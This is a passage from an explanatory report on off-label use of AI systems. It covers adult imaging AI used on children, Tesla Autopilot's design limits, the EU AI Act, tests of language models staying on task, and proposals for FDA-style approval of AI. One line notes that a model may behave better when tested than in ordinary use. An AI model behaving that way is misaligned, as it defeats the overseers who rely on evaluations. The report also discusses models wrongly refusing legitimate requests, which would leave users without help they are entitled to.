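Lunit's program wrongly flagged about 10% of the healthy older children and 26% of the healthy younger ones. One likely reason is that the program may mistake the thymus, a chest gland that is large in early childhood, for an enlarged heart. In a 10-year-old with a history of rib cancer, the program highlighted the right area but labelled it a lung problem, because its developers had not designed it to recognise that kind of tumour.

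The program scores each possible finding from 0 to 100 and reports those that reach 15, a threshold that suits adults. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the threshold to 44.5, the program wrongly flagged about 58 healthy children instead of 134, but it missed 40 sick children instead of 25. The researchers chose and tested the new threshold on the same X-rays, so it might work less well at another hospital.

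Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, had already tested the same program on patients up to the age of 18. Agarwal and colleagues report that its accuracy in that study reached 96.9% when Shin's team excluded children under two and cases of enlarged heart. Off-label use of this program therefore seems reasonable for some ages and diseases and risky for others, which a single age limit on a label cannot show.

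Other programs besides Lunit also have difficulty with young children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes programs trained to detect enlarged hearts using four collections of adult X-rays. With all four collections, false alarms among healthy children under 11 were more common the younger the child was. Correcting for differences in image contrast and quality did not solve the problem.

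### Labels that include children

Few manufacturers seek approval for use in children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a 2026 study of devices on the American market, found that 4.4% had labels specifically for patients under 18. Seven companies, 1.9% of the total, had later extended a device's label to include children. Drug companies have similarly had little reason to pay for a new indication when doctors can already prescribe the drug for that use.

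A broader count includes devices for both adults and children. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites an analysis in which 17% of 876 devices had labels that covered children. But a label can cover children even if nobody has tested the device on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that manufacturers had validated 28 of 149 devices with such labels using data that included children, and 22 using data from adults alone. The review found no information either way for the other 99.

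A doctor who follows one of these labels may therefore have no better evidence than one who goes off-label. Agarwal and colleagues tested Lunit's program on 958 children, which is more evidence than most of the 149 devices have, although the program is not cleared for most of the ages they tested.

According to the same review, American radiologists warned in 2022 about triage tools, which sort scans by urgency. They were concerned that tools trained on adults were moving children's scans with important findings down the queue and delaying treatment. This suggests that some hospitals were already using adult systems on children, but the review does not include a count.

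### From triage to diagnosis

Doctors can also use a system off-label by relying on it more than its label allows. Some AI programs check brain scans for a blockage in a large artery, a common cause of stroke, and alert a specialist to read the suspicious scans first. The FDA cleared these programs only to set the order in which scans are read. A specialist must still read every scan, including those the program did not flag.

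In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the FDA warned that some providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices". If a doctor treats an unflagged scan as normal, a patient may go without urgent treatment. Some programs also do not check every artery in the brain. The FDA, which updated the letter in 2023, attributes its concern to information from real-world use but does not say how many doctors or patients were involved.

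Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, explains how the habit could develop. To decide which scans are urgent, a program has to recognise signs of stroke, so it already has much of the ability needed for diagnosis. A doctor who finds that its alerts are usually right may gradually come to trust them as diagnoses. If enough doctors do this, this use could become normal practice before anyone has tested it. Kim's example is hypothetical, but the FDA's letter describes the same kind of confusion.

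This sort of off-label use would be harder to count than off-label prescribing. Radley and colleagues could compare a drug with the patient's diagnosis because the doctor had recorded both. A radiologist who looks less carefully at a scan because the software did not flag it leaves no comparable record.

Accuracy can also fall when doctors follow the label. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology AI systems did worse on data from outside their original training and testing sets. About half of the systems lost five percentage points or less, but a few lost more than twenty. A patient at a new hospital may fit the label but differ from the patients in the original data in ways the label doesn't mention.

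### Should the FDA refuse systems that can do too much?

Kim blames much of the problem on 510(k) clearance, the route by which 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices reached the American market. Kim argues that comparing a new device with an older one means little for AI, because two models with the same design and training data may behave differently. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting values in its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

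Kim would let the FDA refuse to clear a device because of uses the manufacturer does not propose. Such a power might have kept Acclarent's drug-delivery balloon from entering the market as a saline spacer. Kim expects doctors to use any extra ability an AI system has, whatever the label says. Drug trials at least establish which doses are safe, which gives doctors some guidance when they prescribe off-label, but there is no equivalent safe limit for an untested use of AI.

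Almost any AI system can do more than its label allows. A program for adult X-rays will usually produce some answer for a child's X-ray, and stroke software must be able to recognise a stroke to sort scans. The FDA would therefore need to decide how much extra ability is too much, and Kim does not propose a threshold. If the agency set the threshold too low, patients would lose systems that work well for their approved purpose.

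Kim also wants to require a new AI device to perform at least as well as the older one on recent data that its developers had not used for training. Kim considers moving medical AI to the FDA's drug centre, because the effects of drugs and AI models are both hard to predict from their design. Doctors can judge from a catheter's width whether it will fit a different vein, but they need trials to learn what a drug does.

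However, trials of the approved use have not kept off-label drug use safe, as the CAST trial showed. Kim's call for trials that study how doctors actually use AI is more promising, because these might reveal that doctors are treating triage alerts as diagnoses.

Kim acknowledges that the drug centre lacks expertise in AI and would struggle with frequent software updates. In the long run, Kim would prefer a new centre for medical AI within the FDA, a narrower idea than the general AI approval agency that others have proposed. Kim concedes that this is unlikely to be a priority after the FDA's staff cuts in 2025.

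### Warnings and training for doctors

*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) proposes leaving doctors free to use AI off-label but giving them more information. Manufacturers would have to consider the foreseeable off-label uses of an AI device before approval and describe the risks in its manual. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, so Davis wants the agency to impose these requirements through a binding rule and review it perhaps every five years. The FDA would also monitor devices after approval and work with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make algorithms easier to understand.

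State medical boards could then require doctors to take courses on AI. Davis reasons that medical training prepares doctors to judge an off-label drug, but not how an algorithm will behave with a new kind of patient.

Davis relies heavily on *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case about a surgical robot. The manual warned surgeons not to use the robot to remove the prostate of an obese patient. A surgeon in Washington state did so anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications and died four years later. The state's supreme court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

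The case supports a duty to warn, but it is poor evidence that warnings work, since the surgeon went ahead despite the manual. Many doctors in the fentanyl programme knew the rule on opioid tolerance, yet patients without tolerance still received the drug. Warning the hospital might work better, because a hospital can decide which staff may use a machine and for which patients.

Davis accepts that the new rule could lengthen approvals but argues that patient safety is worth the delay. The training would be harder to arrange because medical boards often lack money and staff, and five states do not require doctors to take continuing education.

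### The UK regulator's workshop

In February 2026 the MHRA invited companies, clinicians, academics and patient representatives to discuss how to keep medical AI within its intended purpose. The agency's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published in June, reports their opinions. It does not present measurements or set MHRA policy. The participants examined two products based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

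TORTUS listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes and letters. Its manufacturer has registered it by self-declaration in the lowest-risk class of devices. The participants tried to identify when it would go from recording what the doctor said to influencing the diagnosis, which would probably move it into a higher-risk class. They also saw a risk that the more reliable the software seems, the less carefully doctors may check the notes, as they are supposed to do.

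Numan, an online healthcare company, offers its health coach Nu as a wellness product, not a medical device. It plans to have Nu explain customers' blood test results. The participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it began to interpret a person's own medical data. They considered a suggestion to walk 10,000 steps a day to be lifestyle advice for most people, but possibly medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug.

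The participants regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease." This distinction seems weak, because a frightened user might react to both sentences in the same way, and a company could change one into the other without making the software any safer.

They had little faith in disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice". They thought regulators should consider what the software actually does, and manufacturers should build restrictions into it. A company could limit the software to a fixed set of topics, block diagnoses in a product not meant for clinical use, or direct users to a doctor when they describe something dangerous. Such restrictions resemble the authorisation numbers in the isotretinoin programme, while disclaimers are closer to the warning on biliary stents, which many doctors disregarded.

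The participants also saw how this could backfire. If a regulated product is restricted from answering a question, the user can ask a general chatbot without that restriction. Patients might then rely less on the regulated tool, in which case the restrictions would make the tool safer without making patients safer. The participants said that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether. They did not explain how a regulator could enforce this, and the MHRA could not do so under its device rules unless the chatbot counted as a medical device.

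They also suggested a system for reporting devices that people use outside their intended purpose, similar to how researchers report security flaws in software. Clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", because patients may not know a product's intended purpose. Such reports could begin to fill the evidence gap on off-label use of AI, though they would not show how common it is.

### Chatbots without a medical label

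A general-purpose chatbot usually has no approved medical use to depart from. Hauglid and Mahler explain in *Doctor Chatbot* (2023) that EU law treats software as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. British and American law also depend on intent. A company can therefore offer a chatbot for general conversation without medical approval, even though anyone can ask it about chest pain. Writing before the EU had settled its AI Act, Hauglid and Mahler feared that even some therapy chatbots would escape the strictest rules.

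Using such a chatbot for health differs from ordinary off-label use in two ways. A general chatbot may not have passed any medical review, while an off-label drug has passed one for at least one disease. A doctor is also accountable for choosing the off-label drug, but a patient can consult a chatbot without involving anyone who has that responsibility.

American law also exempts some software that does have a medical purpose. Since 2016, certain programs that make recommendations to health professionals have not counted as devices if the professional can check the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. The same answer from a chatbot could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the company meant it for a doctor or a patient. Kim thinks the boundary is unclear and could become more so as AI develops.

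Chatbots can also encourage off-label use of drugs. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with pictures of drug labels and questions about the drugs. The 14,300 questions covered 143 known off-label uses of 35 products. An automated checker found off-label recommendations, such as the antipsychotic quetiapine for insomnia, in 15.4% of the answers.

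The checker made mistakes in both directions. Based on a sample of 2,000 answers that people reviewed, the true figure was probably about 16%. This is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, because Lopez-Martinez chose drugs with known off-label uses. Much newer models have since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet and may answer differently.

Lopez-Martinez suggests a filter that would strictly limit a chatbot's answers to the drug's label. It would block some bad advice, but also some good advice, since in the Quebec study off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. A filter based on the quality of the evidence would be more useful to patients, though harder to build.

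Strict limits on chatbots could also deprive people of accurate diagnoses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

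These results make it harder to justify a ban on medical answers, especially for people who cannot easily see a doctor. But MAI-DxO is a system for diagnosis, and a general chatbot might not do as well. The cases were also simulated, whereas a real patient typing at home may forget to mention an important symptom or be unable to get the test needed for a diagnosis.

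## 2016 to 2026: limits on the use of AI outside medicine

Cars provide the longest record of limits on AI use outside medicine. Contrary to the manual, some drivers used driver assistance on roads it was not designed for or stopped watching the road. Software can prevent the first kind of misuse by keeping the system off on those roads, but manufacturers have found it much harder to keep drivers attentive. There is less evidence on language models, but in tests published in 2025, even the best of 20 open models often strayed from an assigned task.

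### A rule the car did not enforce

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a *Level 2* system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. Engineers call the conditions in which such a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. The domain can include road type, weather and speed, and has much the same role as an indication on a drug label.

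In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. Neither the car nor its driver braked. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise traffic crossing the car's path.

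The owner's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of junctions. The highway near Williston was not a limited-access road, but the car still let the driver switch on Autosteer about six minutes before the crash. Tesla already restricted Autopilot by speed and seat-belt use, and it could have restricted it by road type too, because its cars could identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of its hands-off warning depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

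In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to confine their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The agency can recommend changes but not order them. The other five companies replied with their plans, but Tesla had not officially responded by 2021, according to a letter from the agency's chair described in Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

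### The investigation of 956 crashes

A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can require recalls. In August 2021 it began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators set aside 489 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

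In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, where Tesla did not recommend using Autopilot. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, and the car left the road.

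NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 of the frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

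These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were engaged. Tesla had long relied on measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB criticised this method in 2017 because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, also struck a truck turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided this fatal crash too.

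NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design as well as the drivers. The system was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. It also resisted manual steering, and switched off Autosteer if the driver steered anyway. The rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might also lead drivers to trust the system too much, whereas rivals' names generally included words such as "assist" or "team".

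The investigation can't show how often cars using Autopilot crash or how often drivers misuse it. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off airbags or similar equipment, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most of the rivals that NHTSA asked depended mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparing raw counts could make Tesla look worse than it was. The agency therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash. These are good evidence that foreseeable misuse contributed to deaths, but not that Autopilot was more dangerous overall than driving without it.

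### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to change their software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", though the company did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The update made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on drivers when they used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls such as stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer.

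In its filing, Tesla stated that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it worked together with a separate feature for city streets. Tesla did not block Autosteer on other roads, but it did increase its monitoring of drivers who went outside the intended conditions.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by the end of 2025. The FDA has no comparable way to change how doctors use a drug they already prescribe. But a car with the update did not necessarily have all of its protections on. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

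NHTSA opened a review of Tesla's recall update in April 2024, after its preliminary tests raised concerns and it identified 20 crashes in updated cars. It also wanted to know why Tesla had made other changes, apparently related to the same problems, outside the recall. The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it.

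Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires a driver's supervision. It is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs its performance and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining collisions in which the system may have failed to do so, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In March 2026 the agency moved to a more advanced stage of investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and can lead to a recall, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. The case points to a general difficulty with technical limits, since software can't stop at the edge of its intended conditions if it doesn't detect that it has reached them.

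Fatal crashes have continued, including three in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026). The federal records are redacted, so it is hard for the public to judge whether misuse played a part.

### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged Tesla's advertising rather than the design of its cars. In November 2023, it accused Tesla of making its cars sound autonomous. Tesla's website had described a system that could complete trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That description was nearly the opposite of the manual's instructions, much as a drug company's sales pitch might contradict the drug's label.

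In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

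The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. In February 2026, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It also discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, according to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026).

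This threat seems to have worked faster than most penalties for off-label promotion. One reason may be that it was credible, unlike the threat to exclude a drug company from Medicare. A 30-day halt to Tesla's sales would mainly inconvenience people who wanted a new car. But Tesla has not accepted the finding. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla sued four days before the department confirmed the company's compliance, and asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order.

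In October 2026 a federal appeals court ended the class-action status of a lawsuit by Tesla customers over the company's self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court saw no proof that all the customers had read the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. Neither dispute settled whether drivers pay more attention when a system has a more modest name.

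### Warnings, monitoring and blocks

A warning in the manual costs the manufacturer almost nothing and can cover any misuse the manufacturer can describe, but the driver can ignore it. Monitoring lets the car respond to what the driver is doing, provided it measures attention and not just a hand on the wheel. A block prevents a use, but it works only for limits the car can detect.

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise block hands-free driving except on roads that the companies have mapped and approved. A driver on an unmapped country road can't make the mistake that the Tesla driver made near Williston. However, the block doesn't keep drivers attentive on approved roads. NHTSA opened an investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 after two fatal crashes in which Fords hit stationary vehicles on highways at night.

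The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Engineers covered the driver's face or the camera lens, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. With hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system detected everything it should have, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no camera watching the driver.

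The acceptable system, Lexus Teammate, sounded an alarm and showed a visual alert four seconds after the test driver looked away with both hands full. After sixteen seconds it began an emergency slowdown. Seven other systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first fifteen seconds, during which a car at highway speed travels more than 400 metres.

Only the General Motors system took every emergency step that the institute wanted when a driver kept ignoring alerts. It slowed the car, called for help and kept the automation off for the rest of the drive. This lockout blocks use, much as the authorisation number for isotretinoin does. Three systems switched on only if the driver wore a seat belt and the car's main safety features were active.

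The institute tested Tesla's software from before the recall, so its poor ratings don't apply to the updated cars. The ratings also measure safeguards, not crashes. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* states that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. If that is right, stricter limits would make driving somewhat less convenient but not much less safe. Limits on off-label drugs could do more harm, because an off-label drug may be a patient's only treatment.

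### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

NHTSA concluded only after people had died that Tesla should have foreseen how drivers would misuse Autopilot. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires many developers to consider foreseeable misuse before they sell a system, though cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to *high-risk* ones, including many medical devices and many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing.

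The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and their instructions must describe the foreseeable circumstances that could cause harm. A *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must follow those instructions.

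Under Article 25, someone who changes an AI system's purpose can become its provider. If an employer sets up another company's general writing assistant to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The employer must then manage the risks, prepare technical documents and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells one under their own name, can also become its provider.

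American drug law has no equivalent, since a doctor who prescribes off-label does not take on the manufacturer's duty to prove that the drug works. Article 25 is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the new use, but the employer may know very little about the model. The original supplier must normally provide information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious supplier can therefore add that restriction to its terms and leave the employer to document a model it can't inspect.

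The employer might then give up the idea, or go ahead without telling anyone. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but a regulator must first discover the breach. Deployers' duties also don't cover private use, so a patient who asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis has none of them.

The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Under the 2024 text, most rules for high-risk AI, including Article 25, were to start in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval were to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether Article 25 keeps companies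 to a system's original purpose.

### Can a language model keep to one task?

A company that wants a general model to do one job usually gives it a *system prompt*, standing instructions that describe the task. The company might tell the model to book medical appointments and refuse everything else. Unless the company adds a separate filter, the limit works only when the model follows those instructions.

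In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would keep to an assigned role. They asked each model questions that belonged to its role and questions that did not. Some of the off-topic questions were obvious, while others looked relevant at first. The overall score rewarded models for answering on-topic questions and refusing off-topic ones, so a model could not do well by accepting or refusing everything.

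| Model or family | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 80.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 77.8% |
| GPT models | 62–73% |
| Phi models | 48–70% |
| Gemma | 39.5% |
| Llama-3 | 23.8% |

The number in brackets is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Mistral did slightly better than a Qwen model almost ten times as large, so size alone did not determine how well a model kept to its task. The researchers also tried reminding the models of their instructions or of the user's actual question. Reminders of the instructions raised one Llama model's score by 41% and a smaller Qwen model's by 27%.

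Training can help too. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues created artificial conversations in which the user tried to change the subject. Models trained on these conversations kept to the assigned topic better than general models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have surpassed those used in both experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But the experiments do show that a generally capable model won't necessarily keep to a narrow role.

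Even with a fairly reliable model, a company may have to choose between answering more off-topic messages and refusing more legitimate requests. An appointment service might receive 10,000 messages, 500 of them off-topic. If its model refuses 80% of the off-topic messages and 5% of the others, it will answer 100 off-topic messages and turn away 475 legitimate requests. A stricter model might answer fewer off-topic messages but turn away more legitimate requests, and the company would probably hear more complaints about the wrongful refusals.

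Off-topic answers also vary in seriousness, which a single score for keeping to the task doesn't reflect. An appointment assistant that writes a poem hurts no one, but one that recommends a dose of medicine could cause harm.

### Vetted users, missing skills and resold access

Some suppliers restrict particular dangerous abilities instead of confining a model to one task. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

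This arrangement lets a security team look for flaws in its own network without giving the same help to everyone. It could have the same weakness as the original fentanyl programme, which certified doctors but did not check each prescription. Vetting an organisation doesn't show how its employees will later use the model, so the supplier would also need to monitor use.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. One plausible explanation is that a model can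 learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming.

Moonshot had a good reason to try this method, because it published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, in November. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the supplier can't vet them, watch what they do or withdraw their access. Changes to the model itself are almost the only limits that still apply, and in this case the change left most of the ability in place.

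Companies that keep their models on their own servers have more control, but customers can pass their access on to others. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Unlike a box of fentanyl, which a pharmacist can dispense only once, one account could serve many buyers the supplier has never vetted.

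Resold access alone can't explain the rise, since attackers also used open models that need no account. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So by the agency's account, potential victims could have protected themselves against nearly all of these attacks even when the suppliers' limits failed.

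## 2017 to 2026: the debate over drug-style approval for AI

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and some other researchers want AI companies to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. But FDA approval has never confined doctors to a drug's approved uses, so an AI regulator modeled on the FDA would need another way to limit what people use AI systems for. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers has better tools for limiting use than any drug company, but it loses most of those tools if it releases the model's weights. Users who run into a limit can also often switch to another model.

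### An agency for algorithms

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place to prevent harmful misuse. The misuse requirement goes further than ordinary drug approval, which did not require the maker of gabapentin, for example, to show how it would stop doctors from prescribing the drug for back pain.

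Some of the agency's standards could be numerical. The developer of a self-driving car might have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. The agency could also attach conditions to an approval, such as allowing a cruise-control algorithm only on highways. "Off-label use of an algorithm" could then lead to legal sanctions.

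The FDA has no such general power over off-label use of drugs. The power would also be hard to use, because the agency would have to detect each violation. In Tutt's example, it would be simpler to make the car refuse to switch on cruise control away from a highway.

Tutt wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and separate regulators might treat it inconsistently. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to AI applications in each industry. That would leave driving software to the road-safety agency and diagnostic software to the FDA, but a general chatbot might not clearly belong to either.

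The idea has since gained better-known supporters. In October 2026, Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

### Approving the model or the application

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts about applying FDA methods to *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Its 2023 report *Safe before sale* recommends that regulators approve each foundation model before its general release and, in high-risk fields, also approve the products built on it. A fault in the model could spread to every product that uses it, while other risks appear only when someone uses the model for a particular job.

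No agreed tests exist for the first of these approvals. The institute suggests that regulators at first ask mainly for disclosure and exploratory evidence, then set firmer thresholds as they learn. An early approval would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a drug approval, which rests on trials in patients with a stated disease.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more sceptical about using this approach for general models. Its January 2024 memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, followed a discussion among experts in drugs, law and computing. The memo finds that the FDA's approach works best for applications, because testers know what an application is supposed to do. Applying it to the underlying models presents "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying every possible harm in advance. For those models, the memo suggests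 that financial regulation, which focuses on risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide.

The evidence from medical AI supports this view. Researchers could test LumineticsCore because they knew which patients it was for, which disease it should detect and what counted as a correct answer, but they could not have designed a similar trial for everything a chatbot might do.

But approving applications makes use limits more important. If a hospital buys note-taking software built on a general model, the model may also be able to suggest a diagnosis, and the approval for note-taking offers no assurance about those suggestions. All off-label use happens after a product goes on sale, and AI Now Institute also observes that the FDA has much less influence over a company by then.

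The AI Now Institute nevertheless prefers review before sale to enforcement after harm. In *What does the FDA do?*, it argues that later enforcement leaves the hardest work to bodies with few resources and often comes too late to remedy the harm. The Neurontin case, for example, took almost eight years to settle.

### What drug approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as two linked powers. The regulator requires a company to test its product, and it can use the results to keep the product off the market. A company that needs permission has good reason to run the tests the regulator wants. A drug company also needs a good reputation with the FDA, because its future profits depend on drugs it hasn't yet submitted. AI companies release new models often, so they might feel the same pressure.

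Other conditions that help the FDA may not hold for AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and patients take the same one that the company tested. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, which may give it abilities that the tests did not cover. The regulator could then lack test results for the version people use, even if it has complete results for the original model.

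Drug regulators also know where to look for most problems. They can check for liver damage, for instance, and use large trials to estimate how often it occurs. People who test general AI models tend to look for dangers someone has already imagined, and a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone who stole a copy of an unreleased AI model could run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for some kinds of development as well as for release.

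Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. The United States supervises banks much more closely, with more than 60,000 government examiners.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Large training runs need so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect them, and their high cost may keep the number of developers manageable. American drug regulation also developed over decades, beginning with a 1906 law that did not require most drugs to be approved before sale. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

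### The case against approval

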